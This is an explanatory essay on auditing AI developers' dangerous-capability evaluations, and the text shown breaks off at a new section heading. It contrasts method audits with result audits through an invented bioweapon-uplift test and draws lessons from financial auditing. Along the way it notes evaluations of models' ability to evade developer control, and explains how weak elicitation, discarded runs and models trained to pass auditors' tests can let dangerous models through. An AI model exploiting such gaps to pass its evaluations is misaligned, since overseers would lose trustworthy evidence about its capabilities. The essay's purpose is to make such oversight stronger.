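# Auditing AI developers' evaluation procedures versus their individual pass or fail results

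## What an auditor of AI evaluations can examine

Companies that build the most capable AI models test them for abilities that could contribute to severe harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or breaking into computer systems. The company normally designs the test, runs it, marks the answers and judges whether the model has stayed below a limit it set for itself. An audit is an outside check on that work. Auditors can examine how a developer tests its models, whether it reached the right answer about a particular model, or both.

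Lawmakers have begun to ask for audits, but what an audit should include is still unsettled. According to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026), a group of experts will advise California in November on whether to set standards for an adequate audit. Vouching only for a developer's methods would be a smaller job than also ruling on every pass and fail. It is unclear whether an audit of methods can stand alone, and what access and records it would require. An auditor who does not check a given pass must also decide how much deference it deserves, meaning how much weight to give the developer's judgement without deciding the matter afresh.

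### One test from start to finish

Suppose a developer has nearly finished a new model and wants to know whether it could help a beginner make a biological weapon. The developer and its numbers are invented, but the steps follow *Frontier Capability Assessments*, the Frontier Model Forum's April 2025 account of how companies run such tests. The Forum is an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

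Staff begin with a threat scenario, a description of how the harm might come about. The biosecurity experts they consult worry that someone with a basic science education, enough money and a year to spend might try to grow a known virus. The experts think most such people would get stuck at the laboratory bench, where procedures fail and a beginner cannot tell why. The Forum calls this a bottleneck, and the developer decides to test whether the model removes it.

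The developer's frontier AI framework sets out its tests and safeguards for severe risks, along with its thresholds, the levels of capability or risk at which it has said it will add safeguards or hold back a model. The threshold here is reached when a model gives beginners "significant" help beyond what they could have found online in 2023. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) compared the frameworks of six member companies and found that versions of one core threshold described the help as "significant", "meaningful" or "material". It concluded that developers still have to use judgement about how much help is too much. The companies also used different baselines. As of May 2025, Anthropic compared its models with the online resources of 2023, OpenAI with the tools of 2021, and Amazon with whatever was publicly available at the time. A baseline that is updated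 as online resources change can hide a rise in models' absolute capabilities, but a fixed baseline goes out of date.

The developer and its experts write a task set of 200 questions, each about why a described experiment on a harmless virus failed. They use harmless viruses as stand-ins because the same experiment on a dangerous virus would be unsafe and probably illegal. Twenty virologists answer the same questions and get 60 per cent right on average.

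The developer chooses the scenario, the threshold and the questions before the model answers anything. The later steps involve some decisions made in advance and others that somebody makes after seeing data.

Elicitation is the effort to get a model to show its full capability in a test, through prompting, tools or training. A model trained for release refuses many questions about viruses, so a low score could reflect refusals and hide what the model knows. The testers therefore use a version with most of the refusals trained out, give it a search tool, and spend ten days trying out prompts. The plan includes the ten days but doesn't define when the prompts are good enough, which the testers decide by watching the scores. The Forum sensibly recommends matching the effort to what a realistic adversary could achieve, but that also has to be estimated.

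The plan calls for one run through all 200 questions with the best prompt, but the search tool stops responding on about thirty of them. The testers look at the score, decide that the run does not count, and repeat it. They may well be right, but an outsider could only tell from a run log, which is a complete record of every test run, including abandoned, failed and repeated ones.

Two biologists score the answers from the repeated run against a rubric they had beforehand. They disagree on 18 answers, which a senior colleague settles one at a time. The final count is 92 correct out of 200, or 46 per cent.

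The pass criterion, set before the first run, is a score under 50 per cent, ten points below the virologists' score. The Forum sometimes uses the opposite wording and writes of a model "failing" an assessment when it cannot do the dangerous tasks. Some developers preregister their pass criteria, which means that they write down their questions, scoring rules and statistical plan before testing so that nobody can change them afterwards. The Forum sees the value of this but adds that preregistration may sometimes be undesirable, because flaws in an experiment often come to light only once it is under way.

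A score of 46 against a cutoff of 50 does not quite settle the matter. If the 200 questions are a random sample of all possible questions of this kind, the standard error of the score is the square root of 0.46 × 0.54 / 200, or about 3.5 percentage points, and the usual 95 per cent interval runs from about 39 to 53. The top of that range is above the cutoff, and the criterion did not specify whether the score alone or the whole interval had to fall below 50. The developer also ran a small trial in which forty beginners attempted a simulated series of laboratory steps. Seven of the twenty who had the model finished, against four of the twenty who had only the internet, and a difference of three people could easily be due to chance. The Forum advises basing such decisions on several evaluations together, though it admits that nobody yet knows which combination is enough. The safety team considers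 both pieces of evidence and concludes, after seeing all the data, that the model has not reached the threshold.

The Frontier Model Forum notes that developers may separate the people who test a model from those who decide whether to release it, so that testers do not work directly under the pressure of a launch date. A company may withhold a model that passes or release one that fails. The Forum's *Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) describes a capability threshold followed by a threshold for acceptable training or deployment, so a developer can still release a model with a dangerous ability if it judges that the safeguards reduce the risk enough.

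### Method, result and verdict

The evaluation procedure, or method, is how a developer designs, runs, scores and interprets a test, both on paper and in practice. In the example, it includes the 200 questions, the ten days of prompting, the rubric and the 50 per cent line. It also includes habits that may not be documented, such as how testers decide whether to throw out a run. A result is what one test of one model measured, in this case 46 per cent. The verdict is the developer's judgement that this result and the trial together count as a pass.

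Going from a test result to a verdict always requires an inference. *Validating Claims About AI*, a policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), suggests asking what somebody claims about a system, what they tested, and what evidence shows that the test supports the claim. The invented developer claims that its model gives beginners no significant help with a biological weapon. It tested whether the model could explain failed experiments on harmless viruses. The 46 per cent figure could be accurate and the claim still false, for instance if beginners get stuck on something other than lab work.

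### Was it well designed, was it followed, was the verdict right?

An auditor can examine whether an evaluation's design could detect a dangerous capability if the model had one. For example, the auditor can check whether the questions test the skill that a weapon-maker lacks, and whether ten days of prompting is enough. Much of this work is reading documentation, but developers' published reports often give third parties too little information to attest to the quality of the tests. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) proposes a reporting standard with 28 criteria for chemical and biological evaluations to address this problem.

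Besides reading about a procedure, an auditor can use a known-answer test, in which the developer runs the procedure on a case whose true answer is known. For example, the developer could deliberately train a model to be good at virology, and the auditor could check whether the procedure flags it. With enough such cases, the auditor can estimate the false-negative rate, which is the share of dangerous cases that the procedure wrongly passes.

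To check whether the developer followed its procedure, the auditor compares the plan with the run log, the prompts and the marked answers, and asks about any discrepancies, such as two runs when the plan called for one. A method audit is an outside check of both whether the procedure is fit for its purpose and whether the developer followed it. It does not establish whether a given verdict was right.

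A result audit is an outside check of whether a given result or verdict is correct. The auditor can use re-performance, which means repeating the test, or only its scoring, to see whether the same result comes out. If a new pair of biologists marks the 200 stored answers and also arrives at 92, their agreement supports the original scoring but doesn't show whether a score of 46 per cent means that the model is safe.

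Any combination of answers to these questions is possible. Suppose the plan had told the testers to use the ordinary release version of the model, which is a bad design because that version refuses some questions. The testers follow the plan faithfully, the model declines half the questions, and the developer records a pass because the score is low. If the model also happens to be poor at virology, the verdict is correct, but the test did not establish that. The same procedure would probably pass a far more capable successor that refused as often.

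Suppose instead that the plan is sound but the testers don't follow it. They stop prompting after four days instead of ten, and one biologist does all the marking because the other is ill. Six more days of prompting would have added only two points to the score, too few to change the verdict, so the developer's verdict is right even though it broke its own procedure.

An evaluation can also follow a sound procedure and still give the wrong result. Suppose the plan is sound, the testers follow it, and the threshold is correctly set at 50 per cent. A model whose true rate on questions of this kind is 52 per cent would still score below 50 in roughly one run out of four, simply because of which 200 questions the experts happened to write. An auditor who examined the test's methods would find nothing wrong with them.

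### Two published classifications

The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (August 2025) sorts outsiders' work by purpose. Confirmation means checking how the developer's staff carried out their own assessment and whether the evidence supports its conclusions. Robustness means testing the same safety claim by different methods of the outsider's choosing. Supplementation means providing expertise or staff that the developer lacks. In the example, outside biologists who help to write the 200 questions are supplementing. A laboratory that ignores the questions and has its own virologists test the model is checking robustness. If they get dangerous help from the model, that casts doubt on the verdict, however good the developer's protocol was.

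Confirmation is the part closest to auditing, and the Forum divides it further. In replication testing, assessors rerun the developer's evaluation. They usually pick results that are surprising, critical for safety or close to a threshold, such as 46 against a threshold of 50, rather than repeating everything. In a methodology review, they examine whether the test measures what it claims to measure, for example whether questions about pathogens capture the ability to build a weapon or only general knowledge of microbiology. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports a similar recent arrangement, in which one of the four outside evaluators will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment evaluations. In a holistic review, assessors check the reasoning from the results to the safety conclusion for weak steps, such as treating an absence of evidence as evidence of absence.

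These forms correspond fairly well to questions about the result, the design and the verdict, but none is devoted to adherence. The Forum includes adherence in its general description of confirmation, where assessors may check whether evaluations matched the developer's internal requirements. Its methodology review is based on test specifications, rubrics and statistical plans, and the Forum says this review "cannot catch implementation errors". A reviewer with only those documents would not learn that the search tool had stopped responding. Replication may expose such errors, but it requires running the test again.

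Buck Shlegeris, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, makes a different distinction in a LessWrong post, between generating facts and analysing evidence. Somebody who runs a dangerous-capability evaluation or tries to break into a company's computers generates a new fact, whereas somebody who reviews a developer's risk report works out what the existing facts imply. METR, a non-profit evaluator, did the second kind of work in its October 2026 review of a section of Anthropic's latest risk report. Shlegeris thinks the two activities need different skills and sees little reason for one organisation to do both. He also suspects that once risks become serious, outsiders will generate only a small part of the relevant facts and the rest will come from the company. By his distinction, a method audit is mostly analysis, though a known-answer test would generate a new fact.

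He finds it odd that people conflate the two so often, and he names two widely cited papers that he thinks do so, *Model Evaluation for Extreme Risks* and *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026). The second shows what he means. It defines verification as confirming whether a specific claim is true, and evaluation as any activity that measures, characterises or analyses the properties of AI systems or of the organisations that run them. Putting the 200 questions to the model and reading the developer's protocol both count as evaluation in this sense. The definition of evaluation looks deliberately broad. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole organisation, because judging one component in isolation can mislead.

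Other writers use these words differently. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) notes that earlier work distinguished "process audits" from "technology-oriented audits", and uses "audit" only for the technology-oriented kind, so a check confined to a developer's procedures would need another name. In the talk *Making Sense of the AI Auditing Ecosystem*, the speaker complains that people use "auditing", "evaluation" and "red teaming" (attacking a system to find its weaknesses) sometimes as synonyms and sometimes for very different activities. If a developer reports a third-party assessment of the invented virus test, outsiders may have marked the answers again, read the protocol, run a different test, or helped write the questions.

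## What a sound method does and does not prove about one result

An auditor who checks only methods has far less to do than one who also rules on every pass and fail. Suppose the invented developer releases four models in a year and tests each for help with biological weapons, hacking and the ability to evade its developer's control. It reaches twelve verdicts but has only three procedures if staff follow the same written steps for every model. An outsider repeating the virology test on all four models would need forty days of prompting and two biologists to mark 800 answers. An auditor of the method would study one protocol and compare it with the records of four tests.

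### The case for leaving verdicts to the developer

*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) describes reviews in which an outsider checks whether a company keeps to its own frontier AI framework. The paper treats adequacy reviews, which examine whether the framework and its implementation are good enough to contain the risks, as a separate exercise. One way to do a compliance review is to turn the framework into a list of controls and check each one, and this would also work for a test protocol. For example, if the protocol requires two biologists to mark every answer, a reviewer can confirm this from the mark sheets. A method audit includes this kind of check but also covers the protocol's design.

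Auditors who don't check individual results also need less access to dangerous material. To repeat the virology test, an outsider would need the version of the model with most of the refusals trained out, which would be more useful to a criminal than the version on sale. The 200 answers may also contain laboratory advice that nobody wants to circulate. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public firms between 2000 and 2020. The figure comes from other industries and doesn't show how often reviews lead to leaks, but it gives developers a reason to limit what reviewers see.

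Apollo Research's *Theories of Change for AI Auditing* (2023) warned that developers might neglect their own safety work if they could rely on auditors to catch problems, and might use auditors as legal shields after an accident. If an auditor signs off on each pass, the developer can say that somebody else agreed. An auditor who vouches only for the method leaves the decision with the company. But the company could also cite a certificate for its methods after an accident, which weakens this argument for auditing only the method.

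The last argument is that auditing a procedure takes less expertise than deciding a verdict afresh. An auditor who decides afresh should know at least as much as the people who reached the verdict, or the second opinion may be worse than the first. It takes much less knowledge to notice that staff stopped prompting after four days when the plan called for ten. But judging whether beginners really get stuck on failed virus experiments takes about as much biology as writing the test questions did. Homewood and colleagues suggest that a Big Four accounting firm could do a minimal compliance review, and they add domain experts for the most thorough version. So the argument works well for checking whether staff followed a procedure, but only partly for checking its design. Known-answer tests help with design because an auditor can use them to find out that a procedure misses dangerous models without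 having to know why.

These are good reasons to audit methods first, but they concern cost, secrecy, blame and skill. A reader of the audit also wants to know how likely a particular pass is to be wrong.

### How much one pass is worth

In this example, which uses hypothetical numbers, a model has just passed a procedure that an auditor approved. Before the test, experts put the chance that the model is dangerous at 20 per cent. The procedure passes 10 per cent of dangerous models (false negatives) and fails 5 per cent of safe ones (false alarms).

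Out of 1,000 such models, 200 are dangerous and the procedure passes 20 of them. It also passes 760 of the 800 safe ones. That makes 780 passes, of which 20 are wrong, so a model that has passed still has about a 2.6 per cent chance of being dangerous. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the same answer:

chance of danger after a pass = (prior × false-negative rate) ÷ [(prior × false-negative rate) + (1 − prior) × (1 − false-alarm rate)]

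= (0.20 × 0.10) ÷ [(0.20 × 0.10) + (0.80 × 0.95)] = 0.026

Suppose 200 of 1,000 models are dangerous, so the prior, the chance of danger before the test, is 20 per cent. If the test has a false-negative rate of 10 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, 20 dangerous models and 760 safe ones pass, and the chance that a passing model is dangerous is about 2.6 per cent. If the false-negative rate is 50 per cent, 100 dangerous models pass and that chance rises to about 11.6 per cent. The false-alarm rate has little effect. Raising it from 5 to 20 per cent, with the false-negative rate at 10 per cent, increases the chance of danger after a pass only from 2.6 to 3.0 per cent.

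The prior matters a great deal, as these figures show for a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent:

| Chance of danger before the test | After a pass, if the procedure misses 10% | After a pass, if it misses 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.6% | 2.7% |
| 20% | 2.6% | 11.6% |
| 50% | 9.5% | 34.5% |

The prior probability of danger is a judgement, and it will probably rise as models become more capable. An auditor might approve a procedure when experts think there is a 5 per cent chance of danger. If their estimate later rises to 50 per cent, a pass from the same procedure leaves a 9.5 per cent risk, up from 0.6 per cent. This example shows why Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to state their assumptions and to lapse when those assumptions stop holding.

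Even the best figure in the table is above zero. Apollo Research wrote in 2023 that auditors could at best prove that a model has a dangerous capability, never that it lacks one, because the available tests mostly looked at behaviour. Any test that sometimes misses a dangerous capability has the same limit. An auditor who knows the error rates can say how much a pass should reassure people, but not whether this model is one of the 20 or one of the 760.

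### Where the error rate comes from

Nobody can tell from reading a protocol whether its false-negative rate is 10 per cent or 50 per cent. Only known-answer tests can show this, and only if there are enough of them to distinguish the two rates.

*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to looking for the side effects of treatments, explains the "rule of three", which medical researchers use to interpret a count of zero. If none of *n* patients has a side effect, the upper limit of the 95 per cent confidence interval for its true rate is 3/*n*. The rule is meant for samples of more than about thirty. If a procedure catches all of thirty dangerous models, its false-negative rate is probably no higher than 3/30, or 10 per cent. A procedure that misses one dangerous model in ten would catch thirty in a row with probability 0.9³⁰, or about 4 per cent.

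Thirty clean cases is a respectable result, but a single miss would raise the upper limit on the miss rate to about 15 per cent. Some people will also want more than 95 per cent confidence before they trust a test for biological weapons. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* describes a formula for zero counts that works at other confidence levels. At 99 per cent confidence, the limit for thirty clean cases is about 14 per cent. To lower the limit to 1 per cent at 95 per cent confidence, the auditor would need about 300 dangerous models and no misses, and a developer seems unlikely to build that many.

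The guide to side effects also advises asking how thorough the detection methods were, how many patients took part and for how long. An auditor should be just as suspicious of the thirty cases. Thirty copies of one model with slightly different training are closer to one case than to thirty. The cases must also be hard enough. In the virology test, a planted model whose true rate is 60 per cent, the level of the virologists, would score below the cutoff in about 0.2 per cent of runs, while a model at 52 per cent would do so in about a quarter. An auditor who plants only expert-level models will report a low error rate that doesn't apply to the models the test is most likely to miss.

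Some developers may refuse to run known-answer tests or share the results, and the auditor must then decide what to assume. Buck Shlegeris describes this dilemma for risk assessments generally. If assessors use their best guess, a developer with bad figures does better by hiding them. If they assume the worst, people with inside knowledge can dismiss the assessment. When AI Lab Watch gave Google a poor security rating because the company had disclosed little, some people at Google DeepMind found the project less credible. An auditor of methods could instead publish the range. In the example, the auditor would report that a pass leaves a risk of 2.6 per cent if the procedure misses one dangerous model in ten and 11.6 per cent if it misses half, and that the developer hasn't shown which is closer.

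### Runs that nobody reports

A known-answer test measures how often a procedure errs when staff use it as written, but it does not show what they did when they tested the model they wanted to release.

A model that the procedure ought to fail might still pass a single run 30 per cent of the time (again an illustrative figure) because of luck in the prompts and the scoring. If the developer runs the test five times, the chance of at least one pass is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83 per cent, and with ten runs it is 97 per cent. This assumes that the runs are independent. But if the model passes only because it refuses half the questions, a repeat will probably give much the same score.

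In the virology test, the staff discarded a run because the search tool had stopped responding. If they look for faults only after a worrying score, they will tend to keep testing until the model passes. They can do this without being dishonest, because they will have a sensible reason for every repeat.

An auditor who sees only the protocol and the reported run would notice nothing wrong, because the protocol calls for one run and the developer reported one. Yet the pass is much weaker evidence of safety than it seems. In the earlier example, the prior probability of danger is 20 per cent and the procedure misses one dangerous model in ten. If each repeat gives a dangerous model an independent 10 per cent chance of passing, it has a 41 per cent chance of passing at least once in five runs. If the developer reports any pass it gets, the chance of danger after a reported pass rises from 2.6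 to 9.3 per cent.

Repeating a test is good practice if the developer reports every run. A model that passes 30 per cent of single runs would pass all of five runs only about 0.2 per cent of the time. An auditor therefore needs the run log as well as the protocol.

The auditor still depends on the developer for an honest log. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance, and at the lower ones auditors rely heavily on information from the company. Auditors could rule out significant deception only at the highest level, and Brundage and colleagues consider the top two levels not yet feasible. For now, comparing the log with the protocol will catch carelessness and wishful thinking more reliably than it catches fraud.

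### Why twelve verdicts are too few to sample

One compromise is to audit the method and then check a few verdicts at random. Sampling works well on large numbers of similar items. If 5 per cent of a large population are wrong, a random sample of 59 has a 95 per cent chance of containing at least one error, because 0.95 to the power of 59 is just under 0.05. That chance is almost the same for a population of ten thousand as for a million, which is why auditors of company accounts can check only a small fraction of the transactions.

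The invented developer has only twelve verdicts. If one is wrong and the auditor checks three at random, the chance of finding it is 3 in 12, or 25 per cent. Checking six raises the chance to 50 per cent, and checking eleven raises it to 92 per cent. To reach 95 per cent, the auditor has to check all twelve rather than a sample.

The verdicts also differ from one another, so an auditor who confirms that one model is poor at hacking learns little about whether another can help with a virus. People usually sample to find out how common errors are, which is useful when each error is small and they can tolerate a few. But one wrong verdict out of twelve could mean releasing a model that helps somebody make a weapon, even if the other eleven were right.

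The auditor can improve the odds of finding an error by deliberately choosing which verdicts to check, as assessors do in the Frontier Model Forum's account of replication testing. This helps to the extent that the auditor can guess where the errors are. But when staff elicit a dangerous model's capabilities poorly, the model can get a very low score, and its verdict then looks like one of the safest on the list.

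Sampling is much more useful for checking the evidence behind a verdict. If the biologists marked 10 of the 200 virology answers wrongly, an auditor who had a random 51 of the 200 marked again would have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one mistake. If a hacking test produced thousands of transcripts, an auditor could sample them in the same way to look for broken tools or for refusals that staff had counted as inability.

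### Which results an auditor of methods has to inspect

An auditor can't vouch for a method without looking at results. The auditor needs the results of known-answer tests to estimate the false-negative rate, the full set of runs behind each reported result to rule out selective reporting, and a sample of scored answers to check that staff prompted the model and scored it as the protocol describes. Without these, the auditor can confirm only that the written protocol is sensible.

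The auditor still uses the results as evidence about the procedure, rather than deciding each verdict again. Suppose the log for the virology test includes the discarded run, in which the model scored 54 per cent on the 170 questions where the search tool worked. In a result audit, the auditor would have to weigh the 54 against the reported 46, consider the small trial with forty beginners, and decide whether the evidence shows "significant" help. An auditor of the method would report that the staff saw a score above the cutoff before they discarded the run, and that the protocol has no rule for when to discard one. The auditor would then ask the developer to write such a rule and repeat the test. The developer would still decide whether the model passes.

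In practice the two jobs overlap. An auditor who discovers a 50 per cent false-negative rate has weakened the evidence for every pass the procedure has produced. An auditor who reads 54 in a log will almost inevitably wonder whether the verdict was wrong. Auditors should report signs of danger even when these fall outside the contract, and the contract should say whom to tell. An auditor who finds nothing alarming should be equally careful not to overstate the result. The evidence supports at most a statement such as "the procedure probably catches at least nine in ten dangerous models like the ones we tried, and staff followed it", which readers will be tempted to shorten to "the model is safe".

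Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be able to define evaluation metrics and criteria themselves, instead of simply validating the ones a company has picked. A method audit requires less freedom than that. The auditor doesn't have to rewrite the developer's test, but does need some freedom to choose the known-answer cases, because a developer that chooses them can pick ones its procedure will catch.

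### Whether auditing procedures becomes a ritual

The accounting scholar Michael Power is the best-known critic of procedural auditing. Auditing grew rapidly in Britain and North America from the early 1980s, and Power's *The Audit Society: Rituals of Verification* (1997) lists audits of medicine, technology, teaching and the environment among the new kinds. Power worries that auditors come to examine an organisation's systems of control instead of the work those systems are supposed to control. The organisation then learns to produce whatever auditors can check, and everyone feels reassured whether or not the work is any good.

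Because a method audit examines a system of control, it is open to the objection that a developer could have a well-documented protocol, signed at every stage, that would pass almost any model. The speaker in *Making Sense of the AI Auditing Ecosystem* warns of "checkbox exercises that provide false confidence", and Homewood and colleagues include a false sense of security among the risks of compliance reviews.

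In an article in The Independent, published the day his 1994 pamphlet *The Audit Explosion* came out, Power wrote that audits are needed, "and often very demanding ones". He complained that Britain had extended a narrow idea of audit too far and let it crowd out other kinds of accountability.

Checking results wouldn't automatically avoid the problem either. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants hired and paid auditors to measure their pollution, so the auditors were checking results rather than paperwork. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, found that the auditors reported 7 per cent of plants as exceeding the limit on particulates, when 59 per cent actually did. The auditors' readings also tended to cluster just below the legal limit, according to a summary by 3ie (2019), an organisation that funds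 evaluations of development programmes.

The researchers then ran a two-year experiment that placed some plants under a reformed system, which gave auditors better reasons to report accurately. Independent measurements, known as backchecks, showed that auditors in the reformed system were much more accurate. The plants in that system also reduced their pollution. The reform changed several of the auditors' incentives at once, so these improvements can't be attributed to the backchecks alone. The experiment does show that audits can become more than a formality when accurate reporting is in the auditor's interest, and that comparing audit reports with independent measurements is a good way to find out whether they have.

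Known-answer tests allow the same comparison for AI evaluations. When an auditor has a developer test a model known to be dangerous, good paperwork can't affect whether the procedure catches it. This is the best reply to Power, but it depends on how the auditor runs the tests. Apollo Research points out that developers may end up training their models to pass whatever tests auditors use, and suggests withholding some information about audits from the companies. Planted models call for similar caution, because staff who know which model is the plant, or have seen it in last year's audit, can tune the procedure to catch it. The auditor should therefore bring new cases each time and mix them with ordinary models so that the testing staff can't tell them apart.

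## How other fields divide method audits from checks of results

Accountants, laboratory accreditors and judges have all had to decide how much to trust a particular result because the method behind it is sound. None of them now relies on the method alone, but their reasons differ, and some apply to AI tests better than others. An experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat adds evidence about what makes auditors report truthfully, which matters for audits of both methods and results.

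### Testing a company's controls and testing its figures

A company that publishes accounts has internal controls against error and fraud, such as a rule that a manager must approve every large payment. In a test of controls, an auditor taksome of these payments and looks for the manager's approval. In substantive testing, the auditor checks the figures themselves, for example by asking suppliers whether they received the money and comparing their answers with the ledger. A test of controls resembles a method audit, and substantive testing is closer to a result audit.

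The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the rules for audits of public companies in the United States. Its standard on responding to the risk of misstated accounts, *AS 2301* (2010), lets auditors do less substantive testing if they find that the company's controls work. Before relying on a control, auditors need evidence that the company designed it well and that it worked throughout the period in question. The standard ranks four ways of getting that evidence, from weakest to strongest: asking staff, watching them work, reading the documents, and re-performing the control. Asking staff is never enough by itself. In the virology test, an auditor who asked the biologists whether they had followed the rubric would learn less than one who applied the rubric to some of the answers.

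Auditors have to do some substantive testing for every relevant assertion about every significant account, however good the controls look. An assertion is a claim that managers make through the accounts, for instance that the customers listed as owing money do owe it. Where there is a significant risk of misstatement, which includes any risk of fraud, auditors have to examine individual items with that risk in mind.

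The PCAOB explains that internal controls are inherently limited because managers can override them and the people who operate them can make mistakes or lapse in judgement. Auditors ordinarily need more substantive evidence for figures that are more exposed to these problems. AI developers have the same weaknesses. An executive who wants to launch a model can overrule the testers, and deciding whether a run with a broken search tool should count takes judgement under any protocol.

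The standard also rules out the opposite shortcut, in which an auditor finds no errors in the figures and concludes that the controls work. The auditor has to test the controls directly. In AI, the same mistake would be to assume that a procedure is good because its twelve passes all turned out to be right. A procedure that passed every model would have the same record if all the models were harmless.

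Auditors sometimes have to test controls because substantive tests can't provide enough evidence. The PCAOB's example is information that exists only electronically, where somebody could alter a record without leaving a trace in the figures. The auditor then depends on the controls that keep the records accurate and complete. A developer's run log is this kind of record, so the auditor has to examine how the logging system works and who can delete entries.

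The same work can sometimes check both the procedure and the result. In a dual-purpose test, a financial auditor examines a transaction to see whether the control operated and whether the amount is right. An AI evaluation could be audited the same way by having new biologists re-mark a sample of the virology answers, which would show whether the original markers followed the rubric and whether the count of 92 was about right.

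Two other requirements would suit AI audits well. Auditors should make some of their work unpredictable from year to year, for example by arriving unannounced or testing smaller items than they usually pick. They also need new evidence each year about any control they rely on, even if it passed last year, and should consider whether the process or the people have changed. This second requirement would suit AI audits because a developer's models change much faster than most companies' invoicing.

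The comparison with accounting has two weak points. Company accounts contain thousands of similar transactions, whereas a developer's verdicts are too few and too different for sampling to work. Accountants can also often check a figure with somebody outside the company, such as a bank or a supplier, but no outside party has a comparable record of whether a model can help a beginner grow a virus.

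### How accountants audit an estimate

Some figures in company accounts can't be confirmed with a bank. A lender, for example, has to estimate how much of the money it has lent will never be repaid, and nobody knows the answer when the accounts come out. The PCAOB's *AS 2501* covers such estimates, which generally involve subjective assumptions and uncertain measurement. A developer's judgement that a model gives no "significant" help with a biological weapon is more like a loan-loss estimate than a bank balance.

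The standard offers three approaches, which auditors can use alone or together. They can test the process the company used to produce the estimate, develop an independent expectation and compare it with the company's figure, or look at what happened afterwards.

An auditor who tests the process evaluates the company's methods, data and significant assumptions. An assumption is significant if, for example, a small change in it would greatly alter the estimate, or if it is open to manipulation or bias. If the company has changed its method, the auditor finds out why. If the company knows that another method would give a very different answer, the auditor asks why it chose this one. Auditors can easily ask the same kinds of questions about AI tests. For example, the developer assumed that ten days of prompting was enough, so an auditor could ask how much the score was still rising on the tenth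 day.

Auditors may use this approach alone, but AS 2501 still requires them to conclude whether the estimate itself is properly accounted for, so the work is not a pure method audit. The PCAOB also counts it as substantive testing, because the auditor examines the data and assumptions behind a particular figure, not just the company's general procedure for making estimates. An AI auditor could similarly review the prompts, transcripts and reasoning behind one verdict without rerunning the test. This would cost much less than re-performance, but the auditor would have to say whether the verdict was reasonable, which a method audit does not require.

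The auditor develops an independent expectation using some or all of their own methods, data and assumptions. The expectation can be a range, as long as it contains only reasonable outcomes and the auditor has enough evidence for it. For the virology test, outside virologists might write their own questions and find that the model's score should lie between 40 and 58 per cent. That range would include the developer's figure of 46 but extend well past the cutoff of 50, so it would neither confirm nor overturn the pass.

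In the May 2025 guidance *Audit Focus*, PCAOB staff warn that auditors may anchor on management's estimates and give too much weight to evidence that confirms them. Similarly, an auditor who knows that an AI developer scored its model at 46 may find it hard to arrive at 55. Writing down an expected score before seeing the developer's result would help.

Later events can also show whether an estimate was reasonable. If a large borrower goes bankrupt a month after the end of the year, the lender was probably too optimistic. The PCAOB lets auditors use such evidence to the extent that it reflects conditions on the date of the estimate, and cautions that conditions are more likely to have changed the more time has passed. AI models are easier to audit than loans in this respect, because the developer can keep an exact copy of the model it tested. If somebody finds a prompt six months later that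 raises that copy's virology score to 60 per cent, the model probably had that ability when it was tested.

Evidence from later events may come too late. Accountants normally sign off some time after the financial year ends, so they can take into account any bankruptcies in the meantime. A developer that releases a model soon after testing it will learn most of what it got wrong while people are already using the model. A year without incidents after release is also weak evidence that the verdict was right, because perhaps nobody tried to misuse the model in the relevant way.

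### How often reports on controls missed the problem

American accounting also has a record of how well companies and their auditors report on controls. Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after a series of corporate scandals, requires them to report on whether the company's internal controls over financial reporting are effective. If these reports work, investors should learn about weak controls before the accounts go wrong.

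Rice and Weber (2011), in *How Effective is Internal Control Reporting under SOX 404?*, studied companies that later restated their accounts to correct misstatements and that had weak controls at the time. Only 32.4 per cent had disclosed those weaknesses in their original reports, and the share fell over time. The rest, nearly 68 per cent, had issued false negatives, reports that told investors their controls were effective.

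The pattern of failures suggests that incentives contributed. Companies were less likely to report a weakness if they were large, needed outside capital, or paid their auditor larger fees for non-audit work. They were more likely to report one if the auditor had put in more effort or if the auditor or management had recently changed. Rice and Weber also found less reporting among clients of the biggest audit firms, but they are cautious about this result because auditors influence whether a company restates its accounts.

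This weakens the case for relying on method audits, but the study has limits. It covers only weaknesses that ended in a restatement, so it can't show how often a clean report on controls is wrong among companies in general. Weak controls are also easier to recognise after the accounts have gone wrong. The study shows that reports on controls can miss most of the serious cases, but not that testing the figures would have caught them, because these companies' auditors had tested the figures too and that did not prevent the misstatements.

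A follow-up by Rice, Weber and Biyu Wu looked at what happened to the companies next. According to the American Accounting Association's *Now further reason for doubt about SOX 404*, it covered 659 companies that restated their accounts between November 2004 and 2010. Of these, 134 had reported serious weaknesses in their controls in advance. Another 314 of the remaining 525 admitted to weak controls once they restated. Among the 448 companies that acknowledged a weakness at either time, 30 per cent gave advance warning, close to the earlier figure.

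The researchers found no evidence that companies suffered for failing to report their weaknesses. Companies that had reported them were more likely to face class-action lawsuits and enforcement by the Securities and Exchange Commission, and more likely to replace their top managers. The comparison controlled for the size of the misstatement and the stock market's reaction. The researchers suggest that a company can't easily claim later that it didn't know about a weakness it had disclosed. AI developers could face the same problem. If an auditor publishes the finding that a procedure misses half of all dangerous models, the developer will have difficulty pleading ignorance after an accident. A developer that never measured its false-negative rate could do so more easily, unless the rules for audits require the measurement.

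The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) also wanted AI audits to include both kinds of check. NTIA's *Independent Evaluations* (2024) recommends asking whether a system's processes, controls and performance are as claimed, and whether the risks have been reduced enough. One organisation commented that if auditors could be liable for false assurance, AI audits should stay as close as possible to yes-or-no questions. That would favour checking adherence to procedures, because an auditor can give a plain answer about whether staff spent ten days on prompting, but not about whether a score of 46 per cent is reassuring.

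### Laboratories and samples with known answers

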